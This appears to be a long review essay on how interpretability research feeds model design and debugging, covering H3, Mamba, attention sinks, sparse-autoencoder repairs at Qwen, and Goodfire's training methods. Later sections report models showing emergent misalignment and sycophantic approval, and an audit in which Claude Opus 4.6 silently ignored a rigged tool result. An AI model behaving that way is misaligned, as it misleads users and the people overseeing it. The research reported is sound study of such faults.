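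Recall remained a problem. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, proved that the state a model needs for multi-query recall grows in proportion to the length of the text, so any fixed-size state eventually fails. The reason is easy to see. To remember 1,000 pairs whose values are digits from 0 to 9, a model needs at least 1,000 × log₂10 ≈ 3,300 bits, and twice as many pairs need twice as many bits. Their own architecture, Based, combines linear attention over the whole text with ordinary attention over a short window of recent tokens. They trained three models of about 1.3 billion parameters on the same 10 billion tokens:

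| Model | Perplexity | Accuracy at retrieving information from documents (FDA test) | Tokens generated per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.26 | 73.2% | 0.99 |
| Based | 7.43 | 24.4% | 24.28 |
| Mamba | 7.48 | 12.9% | 25.69 |

The three models are within about 3% of each other on perplexity, but the transformer is three times as accurate as Based at retrieving information. The more efficient designs are therefore clearly worse for answering questions about a long document. So this line of work has mainly made models more efficient, while reducing their recall. The closest it has come to extending what models can do is the performance of Hyena and Mamba on extremely long sequences, but for language this was shown on artificial tasks.

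### Would someone have found these designs anyway?

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" was published in March 2022, and the H3 paper applied its idea nine months later, in December. The counterfactual effect of the induction heads work depends on how long the same architectures would have taken to develop without it.

Several facts suggest the delay would have been short. Fu and colleagues took the associative recall test from a 2016 machine-learning paper, and *Zoology* traces research on the skill back to 1969. The circuit research gave a reason to believe the test was important for language, but a group comparing SSMs with transformers might have discovered that by sorting the errors on real text, as happened a year later anyway. Gu and Dao also connect Mamba's central idea to the gates in recurrent neural networks, and two of the three methods they name as closest to their own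 date from years before anyone had described an induction head.

Gu and Dao trace RWKV, a rival design, to an approximation of attention. In the *Zoology* comparison at around 355 million parameters, RWKV reached a perplexity of 9.79, while Hyena scored 10.07, H3 10.38 and the transformer 9.44. So at least one other approach produced an efficient architecture of similar quality, and it does not seem to have needed the recall tests.

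The five papers are also not independent evidence that interpretability helps, because Hyena, *Zoology*, Mamba and Based each share at least one author with H3. People who have worked together will naturally reuse a test that served them well, so the papers look like one research community's use of one finding. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* had a similar impression of the wider literature, in which all the papers that used interpretability to advance capabilities seemed to rely on Anthropic's work on transformer circuits.

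A good test let researchers reject a design after training a tiny two-layer model, which takes far less time and compute than training a full language model. A reasonable guess is that the spillover sped up work on one family of efficient architectures by some months, though nobody has estimated it properly.

### Hybrid models since 2025

Wache, who wrote the case study, thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art and expected the H3 and Hyena papers to do little to shorten AI timelines. That looks right so far for models with no attention at all, but some released models are hybrids. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, both came out in the autumn of 2025 with three layers that need less computation for every layer of full attention. IBM's Granite 4.0 family mixes attention with layers from Mamba's successor, Mamba-2.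 The companies with the strongest closed models publish little about their architectures, so outsiders can't tell how widely hybrids are used.

Interpretability's influence is faint by this point. The less compute-intensive layers in Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear are based on Gated DeltaNet, which combines a Mamba-style forgetting gate with an older rule for overwriting stored associations. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi Linear does test its layer on multi-query associative recall, a benchmark descended from the induction head task. Smaller research projects still use the original task. *Geometric SSM* (2025) compares a new design with Mamba on it, and on a harder version in which several tokens together act as the trigger. The paper credits the H3 and Mamba papers with introducing the task and cites the circuit research only for the mechanism behind it.

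The most lasting idea has been to keep a few attention layers, which didn't come from research on circuits. Gated State Spaces already had a hybrid version, which Fu's team compared with H3. Wache's forecast was too pessimistic about using layers that need less compute than attention as parts of a hybrid model, but the success of those layers is weaker evidence for interpretability's influence on model design than it would be if H3 had outperformed attention on its own.

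### Sinks, registers and retrieval heads

Three smaller cases involve less circuit analysis. The best known concerns attention sinks. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no token holds information useful to it, and trained transformers usually put the spare weight on the first token, whatever that token is. This caused trouble for engineers who wanted to save memory in long conversations by keeping only the keys and values of recent tokens. The model's output degraded sharply as soon as the first token's key and value were discarded.

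Suppose an attention head gives the first token a score of 5 and ten irrelevant tokens a score of 0. The first token gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 10) ≈ 94% of the weight, and each of the others gets about 0.6%. If the first token is removed, each of the others gets 10%, so the head copies irrelevant material about sixteen times as strongly. StreamingLLM (2023) solves this problem by always keeping the first four tokens. Newer models address it in their architecture. OpenAI's gpt-oss models add a learned term to the denominator, so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than 1, and Qwen3-Next has a gate that can shrink a head's output.

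Researchers found attention sinks by inspecting attention weights, which takes much less work than tracing a circuit. StreamingLLM fixes a memory-saving method that didn't work, so the gain is in efficiency. Trial and error would probably have led to the same fix soon, since the failure was obvious and keeping the start of the text is easy to try.

Register tokens come from image models, which divide a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) describes patches of plain background with abnormally large activations. Probes showed that these patches held information about the whole image and had lost much of the detail about their own part of it. Adding a few blank tokens, called registers, gave the network another place to store this information. The fix mostly helps with tasks that depend on individual patches, such as finding objects.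 Trial and error might have taken longer to produce it, because the fault barely affects ordinary classification scores and few people would have looked for it.

Retrieval heads are the closest of these cases to induction heads. They are the small share of heads that fetch a specific fact from far back in a long text, and when they are disabled, the model stops finding such facts. DuoAttention, a method from 2024, stores the full text only for the heads that need it and keeps just the first few tokens and a window of recent ones for the rest. If a quarter of the heads needed the full text, the memory for a very long text would fall to little more than a quarter of its usual size. This too is a gain in efficiency. The researchers found these heads by automatically searching for those whose restriction changed the model's output. Engineers trying to save memory could have run such a search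 without any theory of what the heads do.

### Potts's list and the sceptics

Christopher Potts, who works on language models at Stanford, thinks critics of interpretability are unfair to the field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he lists H3 and Based among its successes, along with register tokens and better steering. His oldest example is from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for visualising image networks to find a state-of-the-art classifier for ImageNet, then the main benchmark for image recognition. If that account is right, it contradicts the claim that no advance credited to interpretability has contributed to a state-of-the-art model, although image networks in 2013 were tiny by present standards.

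Potts also answers the objection that scale makes clever designs obsolete. He points to positional encodings, which represent each token's position in a transformer's input. Researchers studied why the early versions failed on long texts and replaced them with versions that scaled better. The new encodings helped make today's long context windows possible, which larger models with the old encodings could not have done.

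How much interpretability has contributed to model design depends largely on how broadly the term is used. Potts includes informal analysis, such as the study of attention sinks and work guided by intuition and quick experiments. By that standard, nearly every improvement in AI involves interpretability, because engineers always look at what went wrong before they change something. It would be odd to worry about spillover from a field that includes most of ordinary engineering. If the term covers only the study of internal mechanisms, the remaining examples are H3 and its relatives, some of the work on heads and registers, and a few older cases. Potts urges the field to "book some more concrete wins" in improving models.

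The opposing view is that nobody has yet used interpretability to make a major counterfactual contribution to capabilities, and the evidence from architectures mostly supports it. H3 was a real contribution, but the hybrids in the same paper did nearly as well without its main idea, and other groups were already close. People who suspect a larger effect reply that the most important influence is too diffuse to show up in citations. They say many engineers learned how to think about neural networks from Chris Olah's articles, much as they learned linear algebra from a textbook, and that neither influence can be traced to a particular model. Sceptics doubt that these intuitions have helped much, and say that the ones that matter most for building models came from elsewhere.

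## How a development team debugs a model from the inside

Debugging uses interpretability more directly than architecture design does. The engineer already has a model with a known fault, looks inside it for the cause, and changes that model, whereas a finding about circuits improves a new architecture only if someone thinks of a design that uses it. The most detailed public account comes from the Qwen Team, who trained sparse autoencoders for seven of Alibaba's models and tried them at several stages of development. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have described their own cases.

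The work usually has six steps:

1. Collect answers that show the fault, and similar answers that don't.
2. Run both sets through the model and compare its internal activity.
3. Pick a feature or circuit that differs between them, and read the text on which it is most active to find out what it stands for.
4. Suppress it in the faulty answers and amplify it in the normal ones, to test whether it causes the fault.
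5. Choose a repair, which might mean steering the model while it runs, adding something to its training, or removing bad training data.
6. Test the model's other abilities to see what the repair has damaged.

Some steps don't require looking inside the model. The tests in step 6 are ordinary benchmarks, and even when an engineer finds a fault through a feature, the best fix may be to delete some training examples.

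### What happens before a switch into Chinese

Suppressing feature 6159 kept one English answer in English. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) studied the same language-switching fault on a larger scale. Deng was later a core contributor to *Qwen-Scope*, which repeats *SASFT*'s main experiments, so the two works count as one body of evidence.

The researchers asked five models from Alibaba, Google and Meta questions whose answers should contain no Chinese, then used a program to check the answers for it. Answers in Thai and Arabic switched to Chinese most often. After ordinary fine-tuning, only 5 to 12 answers in 1,000 contained some Chinese, depending on the model and the training data.

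To find the features that belong to one language, they gave every feature a monolinguality score,

ν = μ − γ

where μ is the feature's average activation on text in that language and γ is its average on text in the other languages. A feature that averages 9 on Chinese text and 0.5 on everything else scores 8.5. A feature for commas might average 6 in every language, and would score 0. The highest-scoring features for Chinese became the suspects.

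Deng and colleagues then aligned the faulty answers at the first Chinese token and averaged the Chinese feature's value at each position before it. In all five models, the value rose over the preceding tokens, while the model was still writing in the right language. They measured the value before the autoencoder sets negative values to zero, so they could see it change even while the feature counted as inactive. The rise might serve as an early warning of a language switch. But an average over faulty answers doesn't show how often the value rises without a switch, which a developer would need to know to build an alarm.

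They then tested whether the Chinese direction caused the switches by subtracting a multiple of it from the residual stream in the model's final layer, at the last token before each switch. The more they subtracted, the fewer answers switched. Subtracting the English direction instead made little difference. This control matters because subtracting enough of any direction might disturb the model and change its next word.

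This intervention is limited as a repair because the engineer has to know in advance where the switch will happen. Suppressing the feature at every token would avoid this, but Deng and colleagues consider that impractical. The earlier layers also have Chinese features, so an intervention in the final layer has to be large to work, and large changes, or changes in many layers, can damage the model's other abilities. Intervening at every token also adds computation to every answer. The researchers therefore looked for a way to make the model keep the feature low by itself.

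### Moving the repair into training

Fine-tuning on example answers teaches a model which token should come next. It gives no specific signal against drifting towards another language, and a fault that appears in 1 answer out of 100 produces few occasions to correct it. SASFT adds a second term to the training loss:

total loss = next-token loss + λ · feature loss

The feature loss looks at text in every language except the one the model should avoid, in this case Chinese. At each token it adds up, over the chosen Chinese features,

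max(0, f − t)

where *f* is the feature's value and *t* is its average value on text in the language of that token. The number λ sets how much the feature loss counts. Suppose a Chinese feature averages −2 on English text. If its value at some English token is 3, the penalty is 5, and training adjusts the parameters to bring it down. If the value is −4, there is no penalty. The threshold turned out to be important. When Deng and colleagues set it to zero for every feature, the method worked less well in most settings, and in a small Gemma model it increased switching into Russian from 0.57% of answers to 0.90%.

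The table shows how often two Qwen3 models switched to Chinese after training on the larger of two datasets. All four methods start with the same fine-tuning.

| Training method | 1.7 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.81% | 0.96% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning with a reward for staying in one language | 0.66% | 0.70% |
| With a penalty on the probability of Chinese tokens | 0.53% | 0.70% |
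| With the penalty on Chinese features (SASFT) | 0.22% | 0.66% |

The feature penalty removed 73% of the switches in the smaller model, far more than the alternatives, and 31% in the larger one. The raw figures in *Qwen-Scope* show that the language reward removed 27% in the larger model, although the paper prints the change as −14%, which makes the gap between the two methods look wider. The language reward left switches in 0.70% of answers and the feature penalty in 0.66%, a difference of 4 answers in 10,000. The table has no margins of error, so this difference may well be noise.

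This is about as close as the published evidence comes to testing whether knowing the cause of a failure makes it less work to repair. The penalty on Chinese tokens is the most useful comparison, because an engineer can apply it without an autoencoder. Across all 30 combinations of model, language and dataset, the feature penalty cut switching by more than half in 23 cases and had the lowest rate in 28. The language reward was erratic: it raised a Llama model's switching into Korean from 0.37% to 0.95% with the smaller dataset, but beat the feature penalty on the same model and language with the larger one. So the feature penalty, which acts on the model's internal features, was usually more effective and certainly more dependable. The experiments don't show whether it took less work, because they compare only results and leave out the work of training the autoencoders.

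Adding ordinary data did not solve the problem here. Both Qwen3 models switched slightly more often with 210,000 examples than with 110,000. However, half of the additional examples were in Chinese, so this is not a fair test of the engineer's usual remedy of collecting more good English answers.

SASFT is a repair, like suppressing the feature directly, and its side effects were mixed. Deng and colleagues ran seven multilingual benchmarks on the models they had trained on the smaller dataset. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained 0.9 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but lost 1.3 on programming and 2.1 on school mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 2.4 on programming, but lost 2.1 on MMLU and 2.9 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. The average score fell by 0.3 points for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger. The Qwen Team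 describes this as maintaining or marginally improving performance, which is a little generous. A penalty on language features might have harmed translation most, but the translation scores barely changed.

### A feature that the model also needs

Language models sometimes get stuck in a loop and repeat the same passage. The Qwen Team wanted to treat this fault in the same way, and started by looking for the responsible features. They took looping answers, picked a token that occurred in every round, and compared the model's features at that token's first and last occurrences. Because the token was the same both times, differences were more likely to come from the repetition than from the token's meaning. A few features had risen sharply by the last occurrence, and these stayed near zero in answers without a loop.

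The team used steering to confirm that these features were a cause of the looping. Suppressing them reduced looping in answers that tended to loop, and amplifying them made normal answers start to loop.

Training the model with a penalty on these features, like the one for Chinese, could have left it unable to copy text when it should. The features were also highly active when a user asked the model to repeat the question before answering, and when it copied out the options of a multiple-choice question. The team had expected harmful and harmless repetition to have separate features, but the two shared the same ones.

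They instead used a form of reinforcement learning called DAPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores each one, and training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. This can correct only faults that appear in the group. If a model gets stuck in a loop in 1 answer out of 200 and writes eight answers per prompt, only about 4% of the groups contain a loop (1 − 0.995⁸ ≈ 0.04). The other 96% provide no training signal against looping.

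So the Qwen Team caused the fault on purpose. In each group, they added the repetition feature to the model's residual stream while it wrote one of the answers, and let it write the rest normally. The altered answer was likely to loop and get a low score, so the model could now learn to avoid loops from nearly every group. The feature only helps produce a bad example. The reward model still assigns the score, whereas some other methods take the reward from a probe.

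The team measured looping on about 10,000 held-out prompts. With the steered examples, looping fell steeply early in training and reached a very low level in models with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. This result is stronger than the one for language switching because it holds clearly at all three sizes and the methods compared differ in only one respect.

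### What happened to the models' other abilities

In its first, more ambitious attempt to use features in reinforcement learning, the Qwen Team tried to steer the model towards better correct answers, which it could then learn to imitate. Steering wasn't enough to make the model solve problems that need several exact steps. It could also make the text less fluent, and imitating such text might have made the model worse in general. Bad examples are easier to produce, and it doesn't matter if they read badly, because the model learns to avoid them.

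The team gives no figures for the failed attempt, and another team might have more success, but the failure is still relevant to spillover. Adding a direction to the residual stream can make a model do more of something it already does, such as repeating itself or writing in a classical Chinese style. Solving a hard problem also requires the right steps in the right order, and the feature doesn't supply them. If that holds more widely, steering will be much better at fixing a model's faults than at raising the limit of what it can do.

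The scores after training are less clear-cut. Each cell below shows the change in points relative to the model before reinforcement learning, first for ordinary training and then for training with the steered examples.

| Benchmark | 1.7 billion | 8 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | −0.32 / +5.56 | +0.84 / +2.28 | +1.08 / +5.84 |
| Flores (translation) | +0.97 / +2.59 | +0.13 / +0.55 | −0.04 / −0.06 |
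| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | +0.32 / +1.26 | −0.17 / +0.95 | −0.63 / −0.95 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | +1.50 / +0.25 | −0.88 / −0.88 | +0.25 / +0.63 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | +0.05 / −0.10 | +0.15 / 0.00 | −0.33 / +0.48 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | −2.19 / −1.88 | −0.62 / −2.08 | +0.31 / −0.73 |

The gains in mathematics are large and appear in all three models, but the Qwen Team doesn't explain them. One plausible reason is that a model caught in a loop never writes its answer, so removing the loops lets it finish problems it already knew how to solve. In that case, the gain is another repair rather than an increase in what the model can solve. Running the old model several times on the same problems would help show whether it could already solve them, but the team doesn't report doing so.

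All three models lost points on IFEval, and the two larger ones lost more than they did with ordinary training. IFEval includes prompts that require the model to repeat the request before answering. The training may have discouraged some repetition that users want, which the team had tried to avoid, but a drop of one or two points could have other causes. The team calls the overall effect on general ability mixed.

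### Choosing tests and training data by their features

Developers test a model many times while they train it, and every test uses computing time. Many benchmark questions are near-duplicates. A model that can solve a question about what percentage of Candy's spools of thread are blue can almost certainly solve another about what percentage of Gina's socks are red. The direct way to find out how many questions a benchmark could lose is to run a range of models on it and find the smallest random selection of questions that still ranks them in the same order, but this takes a lot of computing time.

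*Qwen-Scope* replaces this with a count of features. For each question, the researchers record which features are active at the last token. They then add questions in random order and watch how quickly the set of features stops growing. Their measure is

redundancy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / F

where N is the number of questions, F is the number of different features that the whole benchmark activates, and cₙ is the average share of those features that a random selection of *n* questions covers. Take two benchmarks with 100 questions each, in which coverage grows steadily from 1% to 100%. The sum is about 50 for both. If the first activates 1,000 features and the second 2,000, their scores are 0.05 and 0.025, so the second counts as half as redundant.

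The Qwen Team checked this against the more compute-intensive method on 17 benchmarks, using 26 checkpoints (models saved at different stages of training). The two methods' rankings of the benchmarks had a Spearman correlation of about 0.85. A team could therefore save compute during development by running fewer questions from the most redundant benchmarks.

Comparisons between benchmarks are less reliable. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, shares 63% of its features with MATH, a set of competition problems, while only 10% of MATH's features appear in GSM8K. The team concludes that a developer who already uses MATH can safely drop GSM8K, although the other 37% of GSM8K's features have no counterpart in MATH. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, the correlation between shared features and similar scores was 68%, rising to 76% after the team adjusted for better models doing better at everything.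 A developer could use shared features to choose which benchmarks to look at, but would want to compare some actual scores before dropping one.

The same features can sort training data. To detect toxic text, the team picked out features that were active more often on toxic examples than on clean ones, and flagged any text that activated one of them. In English, the detector had an F1 score above 0.90. F1 combines the share of toxic texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. With a tenth of the labelled examples, the detector reached 99% of its full performance. English features worked less well on Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic text. The team doesn't report a comparison with a probe trained on the same examples, which would be the natural baseline.

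Their most explicit safety application was to improve the data that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, because that data covers common dangers well but unusual ones badly. The team used a language model to judge which of the model's features were relevant to safety, and listed those that no existing example activated. A language model then used the descriptions of these missing features to write new requests and suitable responses, with some requests disguised in the style of a jailbreak. The team kept a new example only if it activated the feature it was meant for. These examples covered 99.74% of the target features, far more than the same number of safety examples written without targets.

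They then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on general instructions plus various kinds of safety data:

| Safety data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 ordinary examples | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 ordinary, 4,000 synthetic without targets | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 ordinary, 4,000 written for missing features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
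| 120,000 ordinary examples | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

Accuracy is 100% minus the average of the two error rates. With 8,000 examples, the feature-driven mixture comes within a point of the result for 120,000. Alibaba Cloud, which announced the toolkit, claims that training data becomes about 15 times more efficient, which matches the ratio of 120,000 to 8,000. That figure doesn't include the half a billion tokens used to train the autoencoders, or the work of writing and filtering the new examples.

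The middle columns show that, compared with 8,000 ordinary examples, the new mixture let slightly more harmful requests through, and the whole improvement came from refusing fewer harmless ones. This is a real benefit, because a model that refuses a third of harmless requests is annoying and hard to sell, but it helps customers at least as much as it helps safety. The tool arguably reduced how much usefulness the model lost for a given level of protection.

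All of these results come from the company that builds the models, which has an incentive to present its toolkit well. Neither the report nor the announcement names a released Qwen model that the company trained with these methods. The results therefore show what a capabilities team can do with features, but not how much of this work has become routine.

### Ranking features by their influence

The second and third steps of the workflow are difficult because the features that differ most between good and bad answers do not necessarily cause the fault, and testing every feature takes too long. OpenAI's researchers typically use an autoencoder with 2 million features, so removing each one in turn and rerunning the model would take 2 million runs for a single answer.

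Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimate the result of all these removals at once. Let *L* be the loss on a faulty answer, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Let *g* be the gradient of *L*, which describes how *L* would change with a small change in the residual stream *h*, and let *h̄* be the average of *h* over many prompts. If someone reset the feature with direction *d* to its average level, the loss would change by approximately

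−(g·d) × ((h − h̄)·d)

The first factor measures how strongly the feature could influence this answer, and the second measures how far the feature is above its usual level. If each additional unit of the feature lowers the loss by 0.02, so that *g·d* is −0.02, and the feature is 8 units above average, the estimate is 0.16. Without the excess, the faulty answer would be about e^(−0.16) ≈ 0.85 times as likely. The estimate is near zero for a feature that could have a strong influence but isn't active, and for an active feature that doesn't affect the answer. It assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant as the feature changes, and can be badly wrong when the gradient doesn't.

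The researchers compute the score for a good and a bad answer to the same prompt and take the difference, to remove whatever is unrelated to the fault. They tried this on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health advice, which had also begun to misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Using 35 pairs of answers, they picked the 100 features with the largest difference. Some were linked to words in the model's vocabulary that hinted at what they represented, such as "fraudulent", "hypocrisy" and "satan". The researchers then steered the model with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the answers. Compared with the 100 features chosen by difference in activity, more of these features changed the model's behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

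In their second case, a model approved of a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. Testers had sensed similar flattery in ChatGPT before its release, and Goodfire thought internal tools might have traced it. The top-ranked feature in the analysis of 148 pairs of answers was the same as in the first case. It was active on heated political writing, and the researchers called it "provocative". Amplifying it in a well-behaved model raised misalignment by 53% and unwanted approval by 40%.

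Neither diagnosis led to a reported repair. The steering showed only that a feature could push the model towards or away from the fault. A repair was also less urgent for emergent misalignment, because training on a few hundred harmless examples is enough to undo it, and collecting them doesn't require knowing about the provocative feature. A single feature may not be the whole cause either. A related OpenAI post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that several of the features that weakened most after training on bad advice had to do with being a helpful assistant, and that these also affected how well the model behaved. Suppressing only the provocative feature would leave them weak.

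### The same symptom with another cause

Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. From the outside, this looks like Qwen's fault. A penalty on Russian features might have reduced the problem, but Anthropic's researchers asked why those features were active in the first place.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool the researchers used, which consists of two copies of the model. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as close as possible, so the text has to carry much of the information in the activation. These descriptions are easier to read than a list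 of features, but they often contain invented details, so the researchers trust a theme more when it recurs over several tokens.

When the model answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a native Russian speaker. The prompt's mention of vodka doesn't seem to be the cause, because the idea appeared before that word and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

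This suggested that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but mistakenly left the responses in the original language. Training on such pairs would have taught the model to look for small hints of a user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers searched the data and found such pairs.

Anthropic's shorter summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, presents these examples as the cause. That is probably right, but the direct test would be to retrain the model without them. The longer case study doesn't report whether the team removed the examples or how often later versions switched language. Anthropic's published diagnosis explains the cause more fully than the Qwen Team's, but the Qwen Team has better evidence that its repair worked.

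It is hard to say how much time the tool saved. After seeing a few Russian answers, an engineer might have thought to run a simple script that finds every example whose prompt and response are in different languages. The descriptions helped by suggesting where to look, so they are likely to be most useful when a fault has no obvious connection to its cause.

Performance on unfamiliar faults is still modest. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a test in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden flaw. Agents that could read the descriptions identified the cause in 12% of runs without seeing the training data, while agents with sparse autoencoders or ordinary conversations almost never did. The cases of Chinese and endless repetition were much easier because the engineers could see the fault in the output and had a good idea of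 what kind of feature to look for.

### Features and circuits

When an ordinary program crashes, a debugger can show the current value of each variable and a stack trace, the chain of function calls that led to the crash. Goodfire wants equivalents of both for neural networks. Feature-level debugging resembles looking up a variable. The engineer sees that the Chinese feature is too high and lowers it. Circuit-level debugging is closer to reading the stack trace, because the engineer traces the computation back to find what raised the feature.

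The usual tool for tracing a computation back is the attribution graph, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed on an 18-layer model. It estimates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and identifies a circuit behind some of its invented facts. By default, the model tends to say that it doesn't know. When it recognises a person or thing, a feature for known entities switches this default off, and the model answers. Sometimes that feature becomes active even though the model lacks the facts it needs, and the model makes something up.

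This explains a common fault better than a single feature could. It also suggests repairing the model by making the known-entity feature depend more closely on whether the model can recall the facts. The paper explains Haiku's behaviour but does not present a repaired model.

Anthropic's researchers also used an attribution graph in the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. Automated tests had shown that the model sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one example, a user asked it to solve a sum by running code, and the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The graph showed that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the question, and that a feature for numbers ending in 91 influenced the reply more than one for the tool's 92. There were also features for deception, which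 might have meant that the model planned to mislead its user, but the natural-language descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where it gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. They treated this as a diagnosis, and the case study doesn't include a fix.

In these accounts, developers have used features both to find faults and to fix them, but circuits only to explain them. This is partly because a feature is a single direction, so an engineer can write it straight into a loss or add it to the residual stream, while a circuit is a set of many connected parts with no equally simple way to change it. A circuit would be useful despite this difficulty in the case of endless repetition. The same repetition feature is active in a pointless loop and in a copy that the user asked for, but whatever activates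 it may be different. If an engineer could trace the two cases back to where they diverge, it might be possible to stop the loops directly without affecting the copying.

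## Training on a model's internals, and losing an independent check

Debugging starts with a fault that someone has already noticed. The Qwen Team's penalty on Chinese features went further by using the model's internals to shape what the model learned. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, wants developers to do this throughout training. He writes in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) that developers now train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and train again, hoping that their evaluations catch everything they care about. He proposes what he calls intentional design, in which developers look at what each piece of data is about to teach the model and let the model learn only part of that.

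### Arithmetic without the pirate

McGrath's example is a text in which someone does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic, and it also starts to talk like a pirate all the time. Both lessons arrive in the same gradient. To separate them, Goodfire gives each autoencoder feature a score:

score = average over the text of z × (g·d)

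Here *z* is the feature's activation at a token, *d* is its direction, and *g* is the gradient of the loss in the residual stream. The score is close to the estimate that OpenAI's researchers used to rank the features behind a faulty answer. Training moves the model against the gradient, so a negative score means training on the text would strengthen the feature. If a pirate feature typically has an activation of 4 and a *g·d* of −0.03, it scores −0.12. An arithmetic feature with values of 5 and −0.02 scores −0.10, so training on this text would strengthen the two features about equally.

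The breakdown of the real text also included features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which have nothing to do with arithmetic. A person could read the labels and decide which parts to keep. McGrath expects a language model to do this instead, guided by a written set of principles or by a user's complaint about the pirate talk.

The obvious way to act on that decision is to delete the pirate direction from the gradient:

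g' = g − (g·d)d

McGrath reports that this fails. The text is still full of pirate words, and the model can't predict it well without learning to produce them. Deleting one direction doesn't change that, so the model eventually learns another way to produce them. McGrath describes this as fighting gradient descent. A better method would change what training pushes the model to learn.

McGrath says such methods exist, but Goodfire hasn't published the one it would use here. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he gave commercial reasons for the secrecy and added that publishing everything would leave no way to retreat if the research turned out to be dangerous. He also admits that the pirate problem has ordinary solutions, such as generating arithmetic texts without pirates. He hopes intentional design would have the advantage of needing no extra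 data.

Two of McGrath's claims are about capabilities. The first is that models could learn from fewer examples. A rater who picks the better of two answers provides at most one bit of information, while a rater who writes a comment can explain what was wrong and where. If interpretability tools can connect the comment to particular parts of the model, training could use more of that information. The second claim is that developers would get a "dramatically better return to scale", meaning more improvement for each additional unit of computing power. Either would make a given level of capability cheaper to reach. Goodfire offers no measurements for these claims, and McGrath says current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviours.

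### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

The one full experiment Goodfire has published deals with hallucinations, the false facts that models invent. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each of the model's attempts. A program can check a sum, but checking the facts in a long biography means looking them up. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to label the claims that Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller open model from Google, made in long factual answers. They then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's labels.

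The training works like this:

1. One probe marks the factual claims in Gemma's answer, and a second estimates the probability that each claim is invented.
2. When that estimate is high, Gemma looks at the claim again in a separate exchange. It chooses to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a reply.
3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the reply. From the copy's activations, another probe estimates the probability that the reply has dealt with the error.
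4. That estimate goes into the reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts Gemma's parameters but never the frozen copy's.

The full reward is a product,

reward = legibility × relevance × probe's estimate

where the original Gemma supplies the first two scores as written judgements. A reply with scores of 0.9, 1 and 0.7 earns 0.63. A reply that has nothing to do with the claim scores 0 for relevance and earns nothing, however much the probe likes it. Because the probe reads the frozen copy, Gemma can change its score only by writing something different.

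The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations. To get it, Gemma wrote 32 candidate replies for each flagged claim, the probes chose the best, and the system inserted that reply into the answer before Gemma carried on writing. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model invents less to begin with | 10 |
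| Seeing corrections in its answer makes the model invent less afterwards | 35 |
| The replies deal with the flagged errors | 13 |

A developer who trained Gemma this way and then switched the probes off would keep only the 10 points. The original Gemma, with the same probes and inserted corrections but no training, achieved a reduction of about 31%. So roughly half of the headline figure comes from monitoring the model while it writes rather than from training.

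The probes also detected only 56 of every 100 hallucinations that the trained model produced. Gemma corrected about 12 of those 56, retracted about 20 and handled the other 24 badly.

Gemma's performance elsewhere suffered little. It lost 2 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, gained 0.7 on school mathematics, and barely changed on most other benchmarks. It still made about 63 factual claims per answer, so it hadn't reduced its errors by saying less. The number fell to 59 when the corrections appeared inside the answer.

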